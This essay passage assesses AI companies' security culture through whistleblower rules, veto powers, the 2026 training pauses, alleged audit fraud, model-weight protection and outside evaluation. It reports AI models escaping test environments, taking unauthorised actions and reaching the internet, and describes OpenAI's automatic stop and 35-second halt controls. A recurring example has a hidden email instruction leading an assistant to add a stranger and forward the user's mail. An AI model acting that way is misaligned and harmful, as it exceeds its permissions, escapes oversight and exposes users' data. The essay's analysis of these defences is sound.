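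Protection is broader in the EU, where the whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Companies with at least 50 workers need an internal channel, and must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Workers can also go straight to the authorities. An employer that punishes someone who has made a report must prove that it had other grounds. A good disclosure policy sets similar deadlines, and an employee who hears nothing has much the same reason as an outside researcher to take the report elsewhere. But the directive protects workers only when they report a breach of the law, and many security weaknesses aren't illegal.

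Staff at AI companies also speak more openly than they did in 2024. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among their employers. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and a co-founder of Anthropic, Jared Kaplan. Signing takes much less courage when the chief scientist has signed too, and the signatories accuse no employer of anything. The statement shows that staff can discuss the dangers of AI in public, but not that an employee could safely report that the company's own model weights are badly protected.

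### The EU's measures of risk culture

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is unusual in treating culture as something a company should manage. It is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories promise to assign responsibility for serious risks at every level of the company, give those people enough resources and promote a "healthy risk culture". The code lists signs of such a culture:

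- Leaders explain the company's risk rules to staff.
- Staff can challenge decisions about risk.
- People who assess risks are independent enough, and have the right incentives, to give an unbiased answer.
- Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns and know where to do so.
- Staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on what they report.
- The company reminds staff of its whistleblower policy every year.
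- It doesn't retaliate against people who give the authorities information about serious risks that they reasonably believe to be true.

The surveys and the use of reporting channels are the most informative of these, because both can reflect badly on the company. If a company of 3,000 people has received no internal reports in a year, its staff probably don't trust the channel. A yearly reminder about the policy is weaker evidence, because almost any company can send one.

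The code offers these as examples, so a signatory can choose other evidence. It covers large-scale dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control over a model, so it wouldn't normally apply to a leak in an email assistant. It also doesn't require anyone in security to have a veto over a release.

### Giving someone the power to stop a release

Suppose the security lead at the company that sells the email assistant learns of the flaw in its contacts feature two days before the launch at the bank. If she can only advise, she has two days to win an argument with the head of sales. Yudkowsky's Coral would expect her to use up her colleagues' goodwill while she still had more such arguments to win.

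It would be better if she could stop the launch herself and only the chief executive could overrule her, in writing, with a copy to the board the same day. She should also be able to speak to a director without asking her manager, and meet the board several times a year without the chief executive in the room, so that asking for a meeting doesn't look like an accusation.

A security lead with a veto has a reason to stop too many launches, because she will take much of the blame for a break-in but little of it for lost sales. Other managers may then tell her about their plans as late as possible. The company can limit both problems by requiring her to name the attack she is worried about and say what would satisfy her, and by letting the veto lapse after five working days unless she renews it with new evidence. A ten-person company with no security lead can give the veto to any engineer who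 can demonstrate the attack.

An executive who overrules her should have to sign something like this:

> On Thursday we will launch the email assistant at the bank. A hidden instruction in an email can make the assistant add a stranger to a user's contacts and then send them the user's mail without asking. Our security lead showed me this on Tuesday and advised me to wait. I am accepting the risk because the bank's contract has a penalty for delay. My acceptance ends on 20 March, when we will switch off the assistant's ability to add contacts unless engineers have fixed the flaw.

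Few chief executives would want to sign this, and most would ask why the company couldn't switch off the ability to add contacts on Wednesday. The end date matters as much as the signature. If someone at Microsoft had signed a six-month pause in replacing keys in 2021, they would have had to renew it about four times before the hackers used the old key. Signing can become routine, though. An executive who accepts 200 risks a year is probably not reading them, so the board should see the total as well as the worst few.

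Anonymous reporting helps people who don't trust their manager, but it works badly in small teams. If only three engineers have seen a flaw, an anonymous report about it has three possible authors. Investigators also can't ask follow-up questions unless the channel allows replies, and some people will use it to get back at colleagues. A small company might do better to publish the phone number of an outside director.

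Companies need to do more than promise not to retaliate against employees who raise security concerns. For a year after an employee raises one, someone outside their chain of command could review any dismissal, demotion or poor appraisal they receive, and judge whether the company would have done the same if they had not raised it. This makes it slower to remove people who are bad at their jobs, and a few may raise a concern to delay their own removal. But in a case like Aschenbrenner's, it would leave a record written by someone other than the employee or the company.

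In a review without blame, the reviewers assume that people had reasons for what they did. Reviewers looking into Microsoft's key would ask why stopping the replacements looked right in 2021, and would probably find the outage, the missing alert and the unfinished automation. Firing the engineer who stopped the replacements would have fixed none of these and would have taught others to hide such decisions. Reviewing without blame is compatible with the Cyber Safety Review Board's demand that senior leaders be accountable. Engineers should be able to report a mistake without punishment, while executives answer for risks they knowingly accepted. People who conceal or falsify something shouldn't get the same protection.

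The evidence for these practices is indirect. Surveys such as DORA's link low-blame cultures to better security practices, and the Microsoft case shows what can happen when nobody has to revisit a risky decision. Neither shows that giving a security lead a veto prevents break-ins.

### What the pauses of 2026 cost

Rules about authority matter most when following them means giving something up. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped work they would have liked to continue. The table lists the main cases, with a dash where the company didn't say how long the stoppage lasted.

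| Announced | What stopped | For how long | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August, OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks | An unreleased model had escaped its test environment |
| 1 September, Anthropic | Some higher-risk training and cybersecurity tests | Several weeks for the training | Its agents had taken unauthorised actions |
| September, OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A research model had gained limited internet access |
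| 28 September, OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | — | The model "didn't quite meet the bar" |
| 30 November, Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | To improve security and alignment |

The first three pauses were reactions to incidents, so they don't show that anyone inside the companies could have stopped the work beforehand. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI also moved resources towards safety in August. Anthropic's pause was narrower. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) says it covered outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, the riskier training environments and, briefly, the company's own tests. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that Anthropic was the second of the leading laboratories to reveal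 such a pause.

OpenAI was under pressure from its own people before its September pause. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) mentions resignations and widely shared warnings from former researchers, and reports that Sam Altman discussed a voluntary slowdown with staff. It also reports that OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company in that position may lose less by pausing training, because it can use the computers to serve customers instead. OpenAI didn't give this as a reason for the pause, but the shortage makes it harder to judge how much the company gave up.

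The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that employees' objections could hold up a product. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company needed to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI announced the delay the day before its annual developer conference, an awkward time to have no new model to show. But AI executives were due to meet President Trump at the White House on the day of the conference, and a reputation for caution could be useful there. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision publicly, but it isn't known whether she could have held the model back if Altman had disagreed.

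OpenAI has since turned some of this into rules. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published the day it announced the delay, argues that structured safety documents should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In November the company described a system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. Monitoring software also stops a training job automatically if it detects that the model has reached the internet. The automatic stop is the stronger protection, because it doesn't require a manager to choose between keeping to the schedule and heeding the warning.

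Anthropic's latest delay is different because no incident forced it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported the announcement on 30 November. The delay affects pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

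Anthropic's decision to delay its own training in November 2026 was also a change of direction. Early that year it had withdrawn a pledge to stop training if its safeguards fell behind. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* quotes Kaplan's explanation that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The delay counts in Anthropic's favour, but it depended on the judgement of the company's leaders rather than on a binding rule.

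In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, models the effect of the six-week delay. Its median estimate is that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is so small because Anthropic hasn't stopped its other research, so its staff can keep improving their methods and start in January with a better plan than they had in November.

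Anthropic's other commitment sounds smaller but may slow progress more. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable AI. Lifland estimates that continuing this while AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock calculate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026) that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Both estimates rely on the AI Futures Project's model, so they aren't independent, but they suggest that the length of a pause is a poor guide to how much it delays progress.

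These estimates measure how much the delay slows dangerous AI, not how far it sets Anthropic back or whether it protects the weights. If research continues, Anthropic will probably also lose less than six weeks' progress, and less still if the training run wasn't ready in November, which outsiders can't check. But six weeks could be enough to close a serious gap in the security around the weights, which would be worth doing even if the delay didn't slow dangerous AI at all.

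Anthropic will have to decide in January whether its security is good enough to start the run. Before then, it could publish the standard it wants to meet, let an outside assessor check whether it has met that standard, and name the person who can refuse to start the run.

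## Telling a serious security culture from a performative one from outside

Customers, investors, regulators and job applicants usually have to judge a company's security culture from what the company and outsiders publish, without seeing its internal reports or knowing who could stop a release. Nearly every AI vendor publishes something reassuring, so it helps to ask whether a company with a poor security culture would have published the same thing.

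### Why some evidence is worth more

A signal helps distinguish serious companies from performative ones only if the serious ones show it more often. In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 AI vendors are serious about security and the other 700 are performative.

| Signal | Serious vendors with it | Performative vendors with it | Chance a vendor with it is serious | Chance a vendor without it is serious |
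|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty page | 270 (90%) | 420 (60%) | 39% | 10% |
| Prompt advisories that name root causes | 210 (70%) | 105 (15%) | 67% | 13% |

Of the 690 vendors with a bounty page, 270 (39%) are serious, so a buyer who started with a 30% estimate that a vendor is serious learns very little from seeing one. Only 315 vendors promptly publish advisories that name root causes, but 210 (67%) of them are serious. Fewer serious companies publish such advisories than have a bounty page, but the advisories are a much more informative signal because performative companies seldom publish them.

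A common signal can be more useful when it is missing, as the last column shows. Almost every serious vendor in the example has a bounty page, so lacking one is a worse sign than lacking advisories.

Buyers can combine signals by multiplying odds, starting from 3 to 7 that a vendor is serious. A bounty page multiplies the odds by 90/60, or 1.5, and the advisories multiply them by 70/15, or about 4.7. A vendor with both has odds of 3 to 1, a 75% chance of being serious. This assumes the signals are independent within each group. If every company that publishes such advisories also has a bounty page, the page adds no information and the chance stays at 67%. Buyers who treat many related signals as independent easily become too confident.

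Nobody has measured how often serious and performative AI vendors send each signal, so a buyer has to estimate it from how hard the signal would be for a performative company to produce. Someone in marketing can write a bounty page in an afternoon. But before a company can publish an advisory with a true root cause, an engineer has to find the cause and a manager has to accept the embarrassment, so a performative company would have to do most of the work that a serious one does.

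### Ten things to look at

| Indicator | Where to look | Strong reading | Weak reading | How a company can fake it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory history | Security page, CVE records | Gives cause, versions and finder | "Security improvements" | Publish only trivial flaws |
| Slowest fix | Researchers' timelines, release notes | Weeks, and the company publishes the figure | Company gives only an average | Start the clock when it accepts a report |
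| Rejected reports | Researchers' articles | Explains why the attack crosses no boundary | Cites the scope, or never replies | Send a polite template |
| Secure defaults | A fresh installation | Protection is on from the start | Customers must find a setting or pay extra | Add a prompt that everyone clicks through |
| Dated commitments | Archived copies of policies | Kept, or missed and admitted | Wording changes just before the date | Promise only easy things |
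| Outside tests | The tester's own report | Tester chose the methods and published bad results | Company quotes one kind sentence | Ask a narrow question |
| Changes without press attention | Release notes, public code | Fixes flaws nobody had written about | Every fix follows a headline | Label routine updates "security" |
| First to disclose | Dates of company and outside accounts | Company told victims, then the public | Outsiders revealed it | Announce small incidents and hide large ones |
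| Corrections | Old posts and statements | Dated note of what was wrong | Text changes silently | Correct only trivial errors |
| Room to object | Whistleblower policy, severance terms, staff | Staff can name a release that security delayed | Speeches by executives | Cite a delay that had another cause |

Outsiders produce much of the evidence on slow fixes, rejected reports and first disclosure, which makes these the hardest to fake.

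Changes that get no press attention are informative because the company gains almost nothing by making them. Suppose the makers of the email assistant fix the flaw that let a hidden instruction add a contact. A month later, they announce in the release notes that changes to mail-forwarding rules now need confirmation too, though no researcher had raised this. Someone evidently kept looking for flaws after reporters lost interest. Outsiders can easily miss such work, so failing to find it proves little unless the product's code is public.

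Each kind of reader can also get evidence that the others can't. A customer can install the product on a clean machine and try an old attack. An investor can ask how old the oldest unresolved security report is before signing. Regulators can compare public statements with internal messages. A job applicant can ask two interviewers separately about the last release that security delayed and see whether they describe the same one.

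### What a certificate shows

Many large customers ask for a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate before they buy software. In a SOC 2 report, an accountant gives an opinion on a company's security controls, and a Type II report covers whether those controls worked over a period of months. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. Both depend on an auditor who is independent of the company and actually tests the controls.

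Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, sells software that promises to get companies through these audits in days. In March 2026 DeepDelver, an anonymous author writing for a group of Delve's clients, accused it of fraud. In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) analysed 494 leaked SOC 2 reports, mostly drafts, and found the same sentence about security software in 493 of them. According to all 259 Type II reports, the client had lost no customers during the period and experienced no security incidents, so the auditor could not test its response to them. The sentence about incidents was missing the same word every time. Some drafts contained the auditor's conclusions before the client had described its systems.

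DeepDelver also describes a "trust page", a public list of security measures that clients could publish before doing any work. The page for DeepDelver's company listed a penetration test and data-recovery exercises that never took place. The company worried that Delve's ready-made documents would never pass an audit, but Delve assured it that no client had ever failed one. If that is true, the audit can't separate good companies from bad ones, and a buyer who learns that a vendor passed should keep their estimate at 30%.

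In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve denied faking anything. It said that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports, that standard frameworks produce similar text, and that its ready-made policies and board minutes were only starting points. Standard frameworks explain why hundreds of reports describe the same controls, but not why test results are identical and missing the same word. Delve could answer that auditors correct the drafts, but DeepDelver compared several clients' drafts with their final reports and found that only the signature had changed.

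About two weeks later, Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, was more conciliatory. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, he apologised, offered free repeat audits, and said Delve was removing audit firms that didn't meet its standards and had halted automation that touched the auditors' work. He also called the source a malicious attacker who had bought the product under false pretences and stolen data. Both accounts could be partly true, since stolen documents can be accurate. The remedies suggest something was wrong with the audits, though a company might offer them just to calm its customers. DeepDelver's claims about what particular managers knew are much weaker than the comparison of texts. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reported that the start-up investor Y Combinator had quietly removed Delve from its directory.

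LiteLLM, whose software connects developers to many AI models, advertised both SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001 certification. On 24 March, attackers published two malicious versions of its package, designed to steal passwords and keys. TechInformed cites a TechCrunch report that Delve had handled the certification. Even an excellent audit might not have stopped the attack, which came through a compromised security scanner. But LiteLLM named three of its own choices that had worsened the damage: a shared build environment, release credentials that never changed, and a scanner it had not pinned to a known version. This account gave customers better evidence than either certificate had. LiteLLM is now recertifying with a different company and, according to Dholakia in *LiteLLM + Vanta*, looking for independent auditors.

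Other Delve clients had to reassure their customers too. Scape's *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) stated that the company's controls "exist and operate independently of Delve". That may well be true, but Scape's customers wanted an audit so that they wouldn't have to take Scape's word for it.

A buyer should ask for the full report instead of the badge, and read the auditor's tests. A report that lists two failed controls and what the company did about them is better evidence than one that lists no failures. Asking who chose the auditor also helps, as does comparing the wording with a report the same auditor wrote for another company.

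### Promises to protect model weights

Promises about model weights are even harder for outsiders to check, but RAND's five security levels let them ask which thieves a company expects to stop. Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022, explained the levels in a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. Level 1 stops random attacks by individuals, and level 2 stops most opportunistic crime, such as ransomware. Level 3 should stop capable groups without a state behind them, like the hackers who broke into the chip maker Nvidia in 2022. Level 4 protects against moderate efforts by states, and level 5 protects against the best state hackers when they badly want the weights. Ladish guessed that most laboratories were then between levels 2 and 3.

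AI Lab Watch, which follows AI companies' safety practices, criticised three laboratories' plans. It found that OpenAI's standard for "High" security didn't specify which attackers it was meant to stop and was too vague for anyone to tell whether OpenAI met it. Google DeepMind specified RAND security levels, up to about level 4, but only as recommendations, with no way to hold the company to them.

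Anthropic was more specific. It says it has implemented its ASL-3 standard, which is meant to protect the weights against most attackers. The standard excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, about ten other groups with comparable resources, and insiders who can request access to systems that process the weights. AI Lab Watch objects most to the exclusion of insiders, because many employees may qualify and a hacker who takes over one of their accounts has the same access. AI Lab Watch also reports that Anthropic added this exception at the last minute, "presumably" because it had to meet the standard and couldn't meet the old version.

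That explanation of Anthropic's motive is a guess. Anthropic could fairly say that writing an exception into the standard is more honest than keeping the standard vague, and that readers can criticise the exception only because Anthropic published it. It could also defend the exception on practical grounds, since locking researchers out of the weights slows their work. AI Lab Watch itself accepts that very strong security would make a company less competitive if it acted alone. But a company that changes the wording shortly before it has to comply looks much like one that changes its limit after seeing the test result. Anthropic could have dispelled much of the suspicion by announcing the change early and saying how many people it affected.

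Anthropic gave a different reason for keeping the right to lower its safeguards. It argued in its policy that if a competitor went ahead without equivalent protection, the extra risk from Anthropic "would be small". Anthropic promised that in that case it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation. OpenAI and Google DeepMind reserved similar rights. The argument is partly convincing, but it makes each company's promise depend on the behaviour of competitors whose security that company can't inspect.

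Early in 2026, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to stop training if safeguards fell behind, but in November it delayed a training run partly to improve the security around its model weights. The delay is better evidence of a serious security culture than the pledge was, because it held up the company's own work. But it doesn't show which RAND level the company has reached.

AI Lab Watch suggests that companies publish the level of security they would consider appropriate if they had no competitors, and admit when they fall short of it. Few companies with a performative security culture would want to do that. For now, a promise to protect model weights should barely change a reader's estimate of a company's culture unless the company specifies which attackers it will defend against, sets a date and lets an outside assessor check the result.

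### Who decides what evaluators examine

AI companies also cite tests by outside evaluators. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that the leading developers largely control what evaluators assess, who tests, who pays and what the public learns. The researchers work for evaluation organisations and would gain from stronger rules, but their complaint is easy to understand. For example, the makers of the email assistant could hire an honest tester to check only whether it insults people, then advertise the good result even though no one had tested whether it forwards mail to strangers. Brundage (2026) argues more broadly that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than company accounts, consumer products or food supply chains.

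In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with employee-like privileges. Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publication have already begun, and worry that evaluators who share friends and opinions with the staff will stop noticing some problems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes rotating evaluators to reduce this risk, and warns that giving a developer too much control over the evaluators' notes or records would make the assessment less credible.

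Companies have good reasons for some restrictions on outside evaluators. Every evaluator with access to the weights is another person an attacker could target, and a report on biological weapons could teach someone to make one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, supports outside assessments "where appropriate" to confirm a company's claims or add expertise it lacks, but that wording leaves companies to decide when an assessment is appropriate.

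Evaluators responded with AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent AI evaluation. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and helped write the standard, describes how it applies these conditions:

- It asks for versions of the model without safety filters, and states publicly if its access was inadequate.
- It accepts no payment that depends on the results, and discloses any funding.
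- It chooses the methods and controls the analysis and the public report.
- Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information but not unfavourable findings. It states whether any removal affects the conclusions.

AEF-1 makes evaluators' claims easier to judge, but it binds only evaluators, so a developer that dislikes its conditions can hire someone else. Evaluators may also have to compromise to get access. Transluce wrote a policy to meet the standard's requirement on disclosing vulnerabilities, but acknowledges in it that a non-disclosure agreement may prevent it from following its own rules. Transluce still has one way to pressure developers. It can publish without warning a developer first if that developer offers no safe harbor or retaliates against researchers.

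Kalkar and colleagues want companies to pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluator. They also want "insufficient evidence" to count as a valid result, so that a company can't pass by withholding information. Until such rules exist, a reader can check the evaluator's report for what question it tried to answer, what access the evaluator had, how many days the work took, how it was funded and whether the evaluator had the right to publish. METR's account of its terms at OpenAI covered most of this. If only the company has published anything about a test, the test is only slightly stronger evidence than a testimonial.

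Laws will change how much outsiders can infer from the fact that a company has been audited. Illinois will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits of catastrophic risks from 2028. After that, having an audit won't distinguish one large developer from another, though the findings might. California and Connecticut have created voluntary schemes, and in Connecticut a verified company gains some support in civil lawsuits, which gives even a performative company a reason to take part. Draft EU rules, which the Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed, would let the European Commission inspect model weights and the systems that host them, with any level of access that a provider gives its own employees.

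### What ratings measure

The same institute publishes an AI Safety Index that grades the best-known AI companies. In the 2025 editions, a panel of experts graded them on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. The panel used public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire.

An index like this saves a reader days of work and makes companies' policies comparable. But it mainly covers the dangers of advanced models, so a good grade is weak evidence of how a company would handle a flaw in an email assistant. It also can't cover most of the vendors a typical customer might buy from. Like a certificate, a rating based largely on documents has the weakness that it rewards companies to some extent for writing them. The individual marks are worth looking up, because a company can earn the same overall grade by publishing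 a good framework or by acting well after an incident.

### Scoring Cursor and Anthropic

Cursor and Anthropic both sell coding agents, and researchers have published a good deal about how each handles reports. The table applies the ten indicators to the cases known by early December 2026. "Unknown" means those cases contain no useful evidence.

| Indicator | Cursor | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory history | Mixed: 33 advisories by mid-July, none then for git.exe | Mixed: CVE for its shared-settings flaw, none for a flaw it rated 9.4 out of 10 |
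| Slowest fix | Weak: more than seven months | Weak: a flaw found in April was partly open in September |
| Rejected reports | Weak: no explanation until Mindgard published | Mixed: a fairly predictable rule, with a doubtful result for disguised links |
| Secure defaults | Weak: Workspace Trust is off | Mixed: asks about trust, but ran a command first |
| Dated commitments | Weak: missed its five-day reply limit | Weak: withdrew its training pledge |
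| Outside tests | Unknown | Strong: a UK government institute published damaging results |
| Changes without press attention | Mixed: fixed a flaw in three days but issued no advisory | Mixed: says it added a warning before Wiz reported the flaw |
| First to disclose | Mixed: behind Mindgard, ahead of Wiz | Mixed: announced its own training pause, but an outsider spotted its code leak |
| Corrections | Strong: admitted its silence and updated its post | Unknown |
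| Room to object | Unknown | Mixed: anonymous channel, but no known veto |

Anthropic comes out ahead, but its lead is smaller than it looks in the table. Three of Cursor's four weak marks, and its one strong mark, come from its handling of a single report on git.exe. Multiplying the odds separately for each of these four marks would wrongly treat related signals as independent. It is better to count them as one bad case and check whether Cursor has done the same thing since. Cursor has fixed later flaws much faster, but it still sometimes fails to tell customers about them.

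Cursor's record looks more like disorganisation than performance. A company that cared mainly about appearances probably wouldn't have left a security firm unanswered for months and then admitted it. The flaw stayed open either way, so the distinction matters less to customers than it might seem. Anthropic's handling of outside reports deserves more confidence than its long-term promises, some of which it has changed. A customer choosing a coding agent should therefore give more weight to the first four rows, while someone worried about stolen model weights should look at dated commitments and outside tests.

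### Where the method fails

The indicators work badly for small firms. A ten-person company, serious or careless, may have no advisories because nobody has ever sent it a report. A buyer can instead send a simple question to the reporting address and time the reply, or ask an engineer to describe the last flaw the team found and what they changed. A detailed account of that flaw is better evidence than a trust page.

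Private bounty programmes hide much of the record. Researchers who got a quick fix and a polite reply often have nothing to write about, so outsiders hear mainly from those who lost patience and published. Famous companies also attract more researchers, and so more bad stories. A large customer can ask, under a confidentiality agreement, for a list of the past year's reports with dates but no technical details. A refusal doesn't prove anything, but readily sharing the slowest case is evidence of a serious culture, because a performative company would probably hide it.

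Companies will also learn the checklist. In the invented example, 15% of performative vendors published prompt advisories with root causes. If consultants taught more of them to write similar ones and the share rose to 50%, the chance that a vendor with such advisories was serious would fall from 67% to 37.5%, slightly below the figure for a bounty page at the start. Buyers can slow this down by checking a few advisories against the researcher's account and by varying their questions. Some of the imitation would still help existing customers, who can use accurate causes and fixed versions to protect themselves even if the vendor published them only to impress buyers.
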